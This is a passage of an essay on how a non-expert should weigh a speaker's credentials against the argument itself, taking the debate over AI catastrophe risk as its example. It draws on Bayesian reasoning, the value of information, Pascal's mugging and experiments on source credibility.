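In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) described being in the position of the novice in the last row of the table. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a drastic revision of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct to him. So did the rebuttals when he read them, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

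Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At most one of them could be right, so he knew that false arguments in this field convinced him. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore any further arguments, however good they sounded. He noted that this is the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.

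Several readers disagreed. One wrote that judging strange claims is "not actually that hard", and that she had cleared up her own confusion about AI by reading papers and textbooks and talking to friends who did AI research. Another said that, in his experience, it eventually became clear who was right in the dispute between evolution and creationism. Alexander answered that evolution was a special case, because the prior so strongly favors one side and because a community of experts rebuts creationists point by point, which historians rarely do with pseudohistorians.

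In 2013 the AI risk claim was more like pseudohistory than creationism, since few qualified people had published detailed rebuttals. A reader who doubted her own judgement couldn't defer to experts as Alexander had deferred to archaeology professors, because no comparable group had studied the question and reached a settled view. She could still use his test. If the best cases for and against AI risk both convince her, she can't judge arguments on this subject and should go back to her prior.

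She should apply a likelihood ratio of 1 to reassuring arguments too. Alexander recommended his policy mainly for carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about, and he was glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

### Whether authority can screen off the argument

Another early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that he could rearrange a few words and argue just as plausibly that authority screens off argument. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view, which she calls preemption. She holds that when a person recognizes someone as an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons instead of being added to them.

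The usual argument for preemption is that deferring to experts makes a layperson more accurate. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a layperson 70% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the expert is right 79% of the time. A layperson who sometimes sticks with her own answer will therefore do worse than one who always defers, unless she can tell when the expert is wrong.

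Her opinion is still evidence, though. On the same figures, the expert is right 95% of the time when they agree and 79% of the time when they disagree, so her view should change how confident she is in the expert's answer but never make her reject it. Her view would be worthless as evidence only if the expert had already taken into account everything behind it, or if she had no access to the subject except through experts. The truth would then affect her impression only through the expert's belief, and authority would screen off the argument.

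Critics of preemption add that a listener who has set aside all her own reasons can't notice when an authority says something absurd. They would rather treat an expert as an adviser, whose opinion and reasons both count.

Preemption, the view that a layperson should replace her own reasons with an authority's belief, would not justify dismissing Yudkowsky for lacking a degree. To apply it, she would first have to find an authority on AI catastrophe.

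### What a novice can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two people who claim expertise but disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, their interests and biases, their track records, how many other experts agree with each, and what third parties think of their competence.

Goldman was pessimistic about how well a novice can judge experts' arguments directly. Much of an expert's case consists of what he called esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't determine from her own knowledge. She also can't easily tell how strongly they support the conclusion. She may still learn something from how two experts argue. If one answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back, the first probably knows more. Goldman called this indirect justification, because the novice is judging the speakers instead of the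 issue. He warned that a quick and fluent manner is a poor guide, since debaters and coached witnesses can learn it.

A novice who tried this on the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson might not have learned much. One LessWrong reader found it exasperating because the two seemed to be talking past each other.

Goldman treated credentials as third-party opinions. By awarding a degree, a university testifies that the holder has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Lacking a computer science degree should therefore count heavily against a speaker on the parts of the AI risk argument that depend on how software works, and much less on the rest, which computer science examiners don't test.

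He also explained when an additional believer adds weight. Suppose Smith believes a claim, and Jones then comes to believe it too. Jones's belief has a likelihood ratio of its own:

P(Jones believes | Smith believes, claim true) / P(Jones believes | Smith believes, claim false)

If Jones only repeats what Smith says, his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he agrees with Smith 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. His agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree when Smith is right. That might be because he reached the view independently, or because he heard Smith's reasons, looked for objections that Smith had missed, and found answers to them. Tallinn tried the second approach when he searched for a rebuttal around the Bay Area.

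In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could mislead, for instance, if a competent judge examined several teachers and then followed one faithfully. His later agreements with that teacher would add no evidence, but his original choice would be evidence that the teacher is reliable.

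As evidence that financial interests can bias experts, Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies nonprofits paid for, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those drug companies paid for. A novice can often find out who paid for research even when she can't follow it. Both sides of the AI dispute have financial interests.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because novices can eventually check some claims that they can't check now. In 2001 an ordinary person couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. A novice can then extend some trust to people whom proven experts have trained or recommended. The AI risk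 claim is an awkward case because direct confirmation would come too late to be useful to a novice.

Goldman ended between hope and scepticism. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that a novice shouldn't try to settle the issue herself, but concludes that trying to judge the experts won't reliably give her a better justified belief either.

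### The dispute over modesty

In 2017, people who agreed about much else disagreed about when to trust their own reading of an argument. Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally competent person, and that they should defer to expert consensus on most subjects. Lewis worked on catastrophic biological risks and was writing for effective altruists and the LessWrong community, whom he considered too confident in their own judgement.

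Lewis's main argument involves two equally competent people, Adam and Beatrice, who have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks the probability is 80%, and Beatrice thinks it is 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their competence, so they should say 60% too. Adam might want to stay a little higher because he finds the leaves convincing, but he already counted the leaves when he arrived at 80%. If he disagreed with a real expert instead, he should adopt the expert's estimate, because his own judgement would add nothing useful. Lewis compared the layperson's judgement to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock.

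He gave an example in a footnote of how simple averaging can fail. Someone flips two coins out of sight, and both land heads. You learn the result of the first and a friend learns the result of the second, so each of you reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but you should both now be certain that both are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Your friend's number was useful because you could infer from it what he had seen. An argument usually reveals more of a speaker's evidence than a probability does, which is a reason to read arguments even if you plan to defer.

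According to Lewis, if a reader thinks an argument has shown the experts to be wrong, but the experts already know the argument and are unmoved, they probably know something she doesn't. If they don't know the argument, she should publish it and see whether they change their minds. Until then, she should believe what she expects they would think after hearing it. On this view, an unqualified author's argument can matter a great deal, but mostly through its effect on people better able to judge it.

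Yudkowsky published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* the same year. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, describes two opposing views on when someone should expect to do unusually well, and a later chapter argues against modesty directly. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Lewis's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky was criticizing a broader kind of modesty than Lewis's version. Yudkowsky mainly objected that a Bayesian has to use all the available evidence, including what he knows about his own methods. Under modesty, as he understood it, a person must describe himself only as someone who thinks his reasoning is good, and then assume he is as accurate as the average person who fits that description. A machine that really was more intelligent than any human would then have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because nearly everyone who has believed this about himself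 so far was wrong.

He also asked why modest people don't believe in God, since most of humanity does. If they can reject the majority view, they are using their own judgement about when to defer, which modesty was supposed to prevent. Lewis put the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounted the majority because religious people mostly don't form their beliefs independently, and he gave more weight to more intelligent and better informed people, who tend to be atheists. This is reasonable, but it requires a lot of discretion.

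Lewis admitted that choosing the right experts requires some understanding of the question itself. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Similarly, the relevant experts on AI risk could be people who build AI systems, study how such systems might go wrong, or forecast technology, and a reader can hardly choose among them without looking at the argument.

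Yudkowsky did defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a teaching unit on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. The unit failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her when she had heard his reasons and was still unconvinced. He pointed out that an outsider would have trusted him over Salamon at the time, because he had the more impressive record of teaching rationality. This is only one anecdote, but in it the person with the more impressive record was wrong, and trying the unit showed it.

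Lewis is probably right that most people who think they have refuted the experts are mistaken. His rule is harder to apply where no group of experts has examined the question, and he conceded that it helps less there. Deference can also slow a group's learning. A commenter under Lewis's essay reported unpublished simulations in which people guessed a cow's weight one after another, and the crowd approached the true weight more slowly the more each person deferred to the average so far. Lewis's remedy was for people to keep two probabilities, one from their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of everyone else's views, and to announce the first. A reader of Yudkowsky's argument could then say that its conclusion seems 40% likely to her, but act on an estimate of 10% because better judges find the argument less convincing.

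### When the best-known advocates fail to convince

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and was not persuaded that catastrophe was nearly certain. He divided the path to catastrophe into five stages and multiplied his estimates of the chance of getting through each, which gave 2.6%. He still considered that alarmingly high.

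Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He objected to the multiplication, partly because the five stages leave out some routes to catastrophe. He also wrote that the reviewer's complaint that the authors were overconfident was ad hominem and had no bearing on whether the book's claim was true. He attributed their pessimism to the many years they had spent looking for solutions without finding any, and said the reviewer knew almost nothing of that experience.

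Harms is right that the authors' confidence is separate from their thesis, but his explanation of that confidence relies on their accomplishments. If capable people search for years and fail to find a solution, that is evidence that the problem is hard. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they would have found a solution if one existed. A reader can't check this from the book, so their technical record is relevant even to someone who has read every page.

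Harms also argued that inconclusive evidence is a fault in the evidence and not in the idea. A commenter disagreed. Anyone writing a book to defend a position would collect the best arguments for it, he wrote, so if he found nothing convincing in the book, he would count that against the position. The reply in the thread was that this works only if a true claim would be expected to come with compelling evidence, and that someone who doesn't believe a strange idea should usually say that his prior is low. The reply also described the book as a short introduction that shouldn't leave any reader very confident.

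Somebody in the exchange offered to express the update mathematically, and the earlier table has the figures needed to do it. An able reader finds an unqualified speaker's case convincing 40% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so she finds it unconvincing 60% and 95% of the time. An unconvincing case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and lowers her probability for the claim from 5% to 3.2%. The commenter was right that an unconvincing book can be evidence against its thesis, and it must be for any reader whose belief a convincing book would have raised. But an unconvincing book lowers her belief less than a convincing one would raise it, and the drop is smaller still if a short popular book was unlikely to convince her whether or not its thesis was true.

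For a qualified speaker the ratio is 40 divided by 94, or 0.43, and the same reader's probability falls to 2.2%. A poor argument from an expert is stronger evidence against a claim than a poor argument from an amateur, because the expert would more often have produced a good one if the claim were true. The commenter relied on this when he said he had read "the foremost expert's book". A critic who considers Yudkowsky unqualified can't rely on it as much, because the less competent he thinks the advocates are, the less their failure to convince him counts against their claim.

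## When it is reasonable not to read the argument

Many people who hear the AI risk claim never read a full argument for it. Reading a book takes days and checking its author's degrees takes a minute, so they use the degrees to decide whether to start. This can be a reasonable way to decide how to spend their time, and it doesn't require them to change their minds about AI.

### What reading is worth

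Decision analysts use the term value of information for what a person gains by learning about an uncertain matter before she has to choose. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* mentions several ways to measure it, including the most she should pay to find out. A reader pays mostly in time. Roughly, reading is worthwhile if:

chance that it changes what she does × gain from the change > cost of reading

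The first factor is easy to forget. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, covers the extreme case, in which an expert's information is worth nothing because the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever the expert said. So someone who wouldn't vote, donate or work differently because of AI can skip the argument, however good it is.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The theorem doesn't oblige anyone to read about AI, because reading takes time and so isn't free. It also assumes that the reader will revise her beliefs correctly. Someone who is convinced by any clever argument, as Alexander found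 he was with ancient history, might do better not to read the argument even if reading took no time.

### How far a reader can expect to move

A person who gives a claim a low probability can't also expect to end up believing it. If E stands for finding the argument convincing, then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right side is the average of the two beliefs she might hold after reading, weighted by her chance of reaching each. It must equal the belief she holds now. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky concluded that merely expecting to see evidence should not change anyone's mind.

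Someone who gives the AI risk claim a 2% probability, and would act on it only at 20%, should see at most a 10% chance of reaching 20%. Her current 2% should equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, and a 15% chance of reaching 20% would make that average at least 3%. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general rule that nobody should see more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will rise x-fold.

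Her chance is probably well below 10%, because it reaches that maximum only if an unconvincing argument would leave her certain that the claim is false. If such an argument left her thinking the claim was 1.5% likely, her chance would be 2.7%.

A speaker's credentials can matter more to the decision whether to read an argument than to belief in its conclusion. On the invented figures given earlier for an able reader, someone who starts at 2% rises to 17% if a qualified speaker's case convinces her, and to 14% if an unqualified speaker's does. If she would act only at 20%, she needn't read either. If she would act at 15%, the qualified speaker's case has a 7% chance of changing what she does and the unqualified speaker's has none, so a three-point difference in belief determines which one she reads.

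She can't lower her estimate in advance on the grounds that the argument will probably fail. The 1/x rule limits only the chance of a rise, so she may be nearly sure that reading would leave her less worried. Her 2% estimate already accounts for that likely fall and for the small chance of a large rise that balances it.

A supporter who tells her "you'd be convinced if you read it" may be reasoning correctly too. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two rival models that each start at 50%. On average, the data will raise the first model's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if it is false. The supporter thinks the claim is true, so he expects the rise. A reader who doesn't know which model is true has to average the two figures, which gives 50% again.

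Carlsmith applied the rule to people who are waiting for the argument to gain credentials. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below one in a thousand because the argument for it has never had proper peer review. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of a paper in *Nature* within ten years, and such a paper would raise his estimate above 1%, then his estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

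Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. He once published an estimate of 5% for catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that the necessary AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed, but he realized he would be far more frightened than that. Similarly, a reader who puts the risk at 2% but suspects that an afternoon with the argument would shake her badly may not really believe the 2%.

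### How the stakes change the sum

Her threshold for acting is 20% because that is where she breaks even, assuming that acting takes 100 hours of work and would be worth 500 hours to her if the claim is true. Suppose reading has a 5% chance of raising her probability from 2% to 30%, and otherwise lowers it to about 0.5%. The table shows what reading is worth as the benefit of acting grows. Its last column shows the value of knowing for certain whether the claim is true, which is the upper limit on the value of any argument.

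| Benefit of acting if the claim is true | She acts above | Value of reading | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 20% | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 5,000 hours | 2% | 70 hours | 98 hours |
| 50,000 hours | 0.2% | 0 hours | 98 hours |

In the first row she can reasonably refuse a book that takes ten hours, since even certainty would be worth only eight hours to her. In the second row she should read it. In the third row reading is worthless because nothing she expects to find in the book would bring her estimate below 0.2%, so she should act now either way. Higher stakes therefore make reading more valuable only while the decision is in doubt.

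The benefit is the difference her own action makes, which is much smaller than the size of the catastrophe. If the claim is true and her effort would cut the chance of losing eight billion lives by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average. If the claim has a 2% chance of being true, the average falls to 0.16 of a life, which many people would still give up an afternoon to save.

All of this depends on a starting probability that is hard to defend. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, and recommends tools for handling the uncertainty that don't require a probability. Someone who can't say whether her starting probability is 2% or 0.02% won't get a firm answer from the table. She might still spend an hour on a good summary before deciding whether to read the book.

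### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic seems to reward exaggeration. A stranger who wants an hour of her time can keep raising the number of deaths he predicts, and if the probability she assigns to his prediction stays the same, some number will be large enough to make listening worthwhile. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a mugger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets five dollars.

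The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the complaint about AI risk in a 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He called multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism" and a parlor trick for talking oneself into strange behaviour. It reminded him of communism, whose defenders explained away shortages by saying they had to fix the world first.

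One answer to the mugger is that his threat should become less believable as it grows. He can easily add another zero, but if her probability falls tenfold with each zero, the expected loss never rises. This is sensible, though Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that her probability will fall that fast. Another answer is to cap how much any outcome can count. That stops the mugger, but it also implies that once enough people are in danger, endangering more hardly matters.

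A simpler reply may be that a second stranger could threaten the same disaster if she *does* pay. If she has no reason to believe either stranger, the threats cancel. If she is known for paying, more people will threaten her whether or not they have any powers, so each threat becomes weaker evidence.

These answers work best against someone who gives no reasons. A good argument makes a warning more credible than its opposite, and the AI risk claim at least comes with an argument. Its supporters also deny that they rely on tiny probabilities. Even the reviewer who rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty put the risk at 2.6%, which is higher than some risks people insure their houses against.

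That won't persuade someone who thinks the probability is tiny. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who once estimated it at one in five million. Thorstad later called that too generous, while doubting that such estimates make methodological sense. Someone whose estimate is one in five million should be at least 99.99% sure that she will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%, and if she is that sure, she has little reason to read the argument.

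For everyone else, the practical way to handle cranks is to give each of them very little time at first. Time spent on one warning is taken from others, so if the first ten minutes turn up only assertions, a huge predicted death toll isn't a reason to keep reading.

### Judging an idea by its company

Cegłowski had read the case for AI risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and about half of his talk disputes it directly. He pointed out, for instance, that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not get an unwilling cat into a carrier. The other half gives reasons to stay away from an argument even when one can't find a flaw in it.

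Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's talk, their case seems irrefutable. If the listener considers only the merits of the argument, which Cegłowski called the inside view, she should join them. If she takes the outside view, she should notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski knew he was easy to persuade. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through Vermont at night, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

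The AI risk claim looked to him like "Religion 2.0", with an all-powerful being, a coming judgement, several routes to immortality and an urgent need for money. He also thought it made believers grandiose and manipulative.

The second complaint is about how the belief affects people, and it would be just as fair if the claim were true, so it isn't evidence against the claim. The resemblance to religion is a better reason to discount what believers say. If the idea meets a religious need, people would spread it whether or not it was true, so hearing it from them should leave a listener close to her prior.

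Predictions that the world is about to end have a poor record, so a listener who puts the AI risk claim in that reference class should start with a low prior. One LessWrong reader accepted this in response to the talk, but said that membership of a suspect class justifies only one update. Suppose a listener at 20% decides that the resemblance to failed prophecies has a likelihood ratio of one fifth, which takes her to about 5%. If she then counts the immortality, the urgency and the request for money as three more pieces of equally strong evidence, she ends at 0.04%. But failed prophecies usually have these features together, so she has counted one resemblance four times. If she had already used failed prophecies to set her 20%, she should not have made even the first update.

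She also learns nothing new when someone repeats the comparison. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk almost ten years after he gave it. A reader who had allowed for the resemblance in 2016 had no reason to adjust for it again.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) agreed that looking like a crank is evidence, but held that it counts for little once the listener has heard the argument. It objected that a listener relying on the outside view would also have dismissed the agronomist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, since hardly anyone else in history has saved that many. This objection is fair against someone who never lets an argument override the outside view. But Borlaug was chosen with hindsight, and a listener who disbelieved everyone who promised to save a billion lives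 would almost always have been right.

MIRI's other comparison is stronger. A clown who says "2+2=4" is as easy to mock as one who says "2+2=5", so mockery doesn't help anyone tell which is right. Finding a contradiction works only against the clown who says "2+2=5".

### Engineers, and the minute it takes to read a CV

Most engineers who build machine-learning systems have a reasonable case for staying out of the debate. Its outcome would not change their work this week, and their training may not help them much. One LessWrong commenter thought a student could spend six years on a machine-learning PhD without hearing a word about the dangers of general AI. Engineers can also do something about nearer problems. Cegłowski compared worrying about superintelligence to the physicists of 1945 worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were building nuclear weapons.

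But those physicists did check the atmosphere and found a satisfactory margin of safety. MIRI argued that attention to one danger tends to draw attention to others, and that starting early wastes little effort if the problem turns out to be easy and saves a great deal if it is hard. An engineer can also check the technical steps faster than most people and has more ways to act on the result, such as changing projects. Her excuse for not reading is therefore poor if she works on the most capable systems, though it is good if she writes parcel-sorting software.

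In another LessWrong exchange, one participant held that only people with industry experience or academic qualifications are worth listening to on AI risk. His opponent answered that a listener can instead check whether what a speaker says is correct. He added that credentials can't settle a question on which the experts disagree, and that the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell have impeccable credentials but opposite views. The first replied that few people have time to check, and that everyone takes medical problems to a doctor. The second said he would happily accept credentials as a rule of thumb for people who lack the time, skill or motivation to judge for themselves.

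It seems reasonable to use a speaker's CV as a first filter. Credentials are a less reliable filter here than in medicine, because doctors find out whether their patients recover, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about AI catastrophe. Any filter also does more harm when everyone uses the same one. If no qualified person reads unqualified authors, a correct argument from one of them could go unexamined indefinitely. A careful reader who reports what she found is useful to thousands of people who don't read the argument, so her reading is worth more than its benefit to her own decisions.

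Someone who declines to read the argument can honestly say that she thinks its claim is unlikely and has better uses for her time. If she gave the claim a 2% probability before, she still gives it about 2%. She would need to have found a flaw herself, or know of someone reliable who has, before saying that the argument is refuted.

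## Experiments on how people weigh a speaker against an argument

The calculations so far describe how a listener should use facts about a speaker. Psychologists have also tested how people actually use them, mostly in invented scenarios about medicines and consumer goods. None of the scenarios described here concerns AI, so the results apply to the AI dispute only if people judge warnings about AI much as they judge the claims in these scenarios.

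### A journal and a junk email

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another. In one of them, Dave says that a new drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. He mentions either fifty experiments or one, and he has read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other character should be. Each student saw all four combinations, on different topics.

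The source mattered more than the amount of evidence. The published statistics imply that moving the report from the email to *Science* raised the rating by about 2.9 points on average, and replacing one experiment with fifty raised it by about 1.8. Students found a single experiment in *Science* about a point more convincing than fifty in the email.

Hahn and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the two effects combine. If a good source adds a fixed amount to an argument's strength, fifty experiments should improve Dave's case equally wherever he read about them. On the Bayesian model, the extra experiments should help less in the email, because an unreliable source might report fifty experiments whether or not anyone had done them. The students' ratings fitted the Bayesian model better. The extra experiments added about 2.3 points in *Science* and 1.3 in the email.

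The model also limits how much reported evidence can raise a listener's confidence. If the speaker's reliability is 0.6 and an unreliable speaker has a 50% chance of making the claim, the earlier formula for a bare assertion gives a likelihood ratio of at most 4. A listener who starts at 5% can then reach only about 17% on the speaker's word, however much evidence he says there is. To become more confident than that, she has to check some of the evidence herself or hear it from someone else. An outsider who wants to convince sceptics about AI risk therefore gains more by giving them one step they can check than by asking them to trust ten.

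In a second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading a message recommending it. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The strong version was based on ingredients and scientific tests, the weaker one on athletes' testimonials, and the very weak one on bubbles. The watchdog changed beliefs by about 1.8 points more than the email when the message used athletes' testimonials. With the scientific tests, the email changed them by about 0.7 points more, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

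The students couldn't check the tests, so a strict Bayesian should still have cared whether a watchdog or a spammer was reporting them. That makes it hard to read the result as screening off, in which a good argument makes the source irrelevant. Hahn and colleagues thought the result was compatible with their account, because beliefs that are already high have less room to rise. That may be right, but the account then allows the source to matter either more or less as the evidence improves. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment is better evidence that source and content interact than that people combine them in the right proportions.

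### Readers with a stake in the answer

Older research examined when people pay attention to the argument at all. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published the classic study in 1981. According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), they found that the source's reliability determined how persuasive a message was when the issue had little personal relevance for the audience, while the strength of the argument determined it when the issue had a lot.

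In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard about a message respond mainly to its content, while people who don't think hard rely on shortcuts. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* gives "experts' statements are valid" as an example of such a shortcut, and notes that people use it when they are unable or unwilling to put in much effort.

So a reader who thinks AI could affect her own life will probably pay more attention to Yudkowsky's reasons and less to his education than someone who finds the subject remote. This isn't always an improvement, because caring about a question doesn't make anyone better at judging it. The novice in the earlier table should end at 17% or 7%, depending on who made the convincing case. If she ignores the speaker, she ends at about 10% both times, which is too low in one case and too high in the other.

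Even people who think hard about a message can be influenced by its source. Collins and colleagues cite work by Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, who found that a source's expertise can change the direction of people's thoughts when the task is important and the message ambiguous. Arguments about AI risk have often had gaps, and a committed reader may, without noticing, fill them more generously for a professor than for an amateur. Some of that is justified, but she should then not count the speaker's credentials again when she judges the whole argument.

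Collins and colleagues also doubt that people separate source and content as neatly as the model suggests. The FIZZ drink mattered little to the students personally, yet they responded to both the message and its sender.

### Which attacks on a scientist work

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) directly compared several complaints about a speaker. They showed people scientific claims, such as one by a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

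Barnes and colleagues tested 439 American college students and then a more varied sample of 199 American adults. Each person saw one example of each attack, and the researchers compared the person's rating with the average rating for the same claim without an attack. In the table, *d* is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the shifts varied. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

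| Attack | Shift, students | *d* | Shift, adults | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Peers consider him sloppy | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Paid by a company that benefits | −0.59 | 0.41 | −0.83 | 0.58 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | 0.58 | −0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | 0.51 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
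| Flawed study, such as one with no control group | −0.63 | 0.44 | −0.57 | 0.39 |

The attacks on education and competence had no statistically significant effect in either group. The samples were large enough to make this result informative. Among the students, any effect of the poor degree was probably no larger than a fifth of a point. A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study itself.

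This is only weak evidence against the view that the public rejects AI warnings because Yudkowsky has no degree. Dr. Martinez had a doctorate, a university post and a study, and the attack only made his doctorate less impressive. A self-taught writer with an argument and no data is in a much weaker position. In *The impact of commentators' expertise and opinion in health communication*, Ciccione, Lakhlifi and colleagues showed 1,984 French participants fictitious new medical tools with comments from people of varying expertise, and the commentator's expertise did matter.

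The participants had less excuse for ignoring the report of sloppiness. If a researcher's peers think he is careless, his results are more likely to be wrong, so a Bayesian should trust his results less. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and good intentions than about his ability. That may be true only of laypeople. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods counted for much more than his funding. Its participants were scientists, which may explain the difference.

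The fraud results are easier to defend. Participants treated fabricated data in an old paper about the same as fabricated data in the study at issue, although the latter might be expected to matter more. Barnes and colleagues suggest that either attack may remove most of the trust, so a further one would have little effect. That fits the source reliability model, in which distrust alone can't lower belief below the prior.

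Listeners may also be unable to disregard attacks on a speaker's character when told to. Courts sometimes direct jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, started from the intuition that such evidence still affects what jurors believe, and asked whether it does. If that intuition is right, telling readers to ignore Yudkowsky's education won't achieve much, and telling them how little it should count would be more useful.

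### Speaking against one's own interest

The strong reaction to conflicts of interest makes sense if people distinguish bias from ignorance. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, give the example of a politician who keeps defending his party's disastrous policies. People expect him to praise the party's one successful policy too. If they had concluded only that he was unreliable, they would expect him to be wrong about that policy as well, and so to criticize it.

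In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses, and a biased source says whatever suits his side. Suppose, with invented figures, that a speaker has an 80% chance of being an expert and a 50% chance of being biased in a known direction. If his claim suits that bias, he would make it 95% of the time when it is true and 55% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If his claim goes against that bias, the figures are 45% and 5%, and the ratio is 9. This is the same ratio as for a speaker known to be impartial, because a biased speaker would never have made the claim.

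A listener who gives the AI risk claim a 5% probability would raise it to 8% in the first case and 32% in the second. The Institute's staff fit the first case because they depended on donations from people worried about AI. A researcher paid to build AI systems who gives the same warning fits the second, unless he gains by making his product sound powerful. So some of the extra weight people give to a credentialed insider may have little to do with his credentials.

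Young and de‐Wit tested the model in two studies, the second preregistered, using dialogues about government policy in a fictional country. They fed each participant's starting beliefs into the model and compared its output with the beliefs the participant reported after hearing the source. They concluded that the model predicted the changes well.

### What surprising claims do to trust

An earlier calculation showed that a listener should consider a speaker less reliable after he says something she finds improbable. Collins and colleagues tested whether people do this when they have no other sign that the speaker is wrong. In some versions of one scenario, Michael says that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and in others he says that plenty to drink is. He is described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants rated his reliability from 0 to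 10 before and after learning what he said.

Among 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, surprising claims lowered the speaker's rating by 1.12 points and expected claims raised it by 0.45. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points. Surprising claims lowered it by 0.20, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so it is unclear from the second experiment whether surprising claims affected the rating at all.

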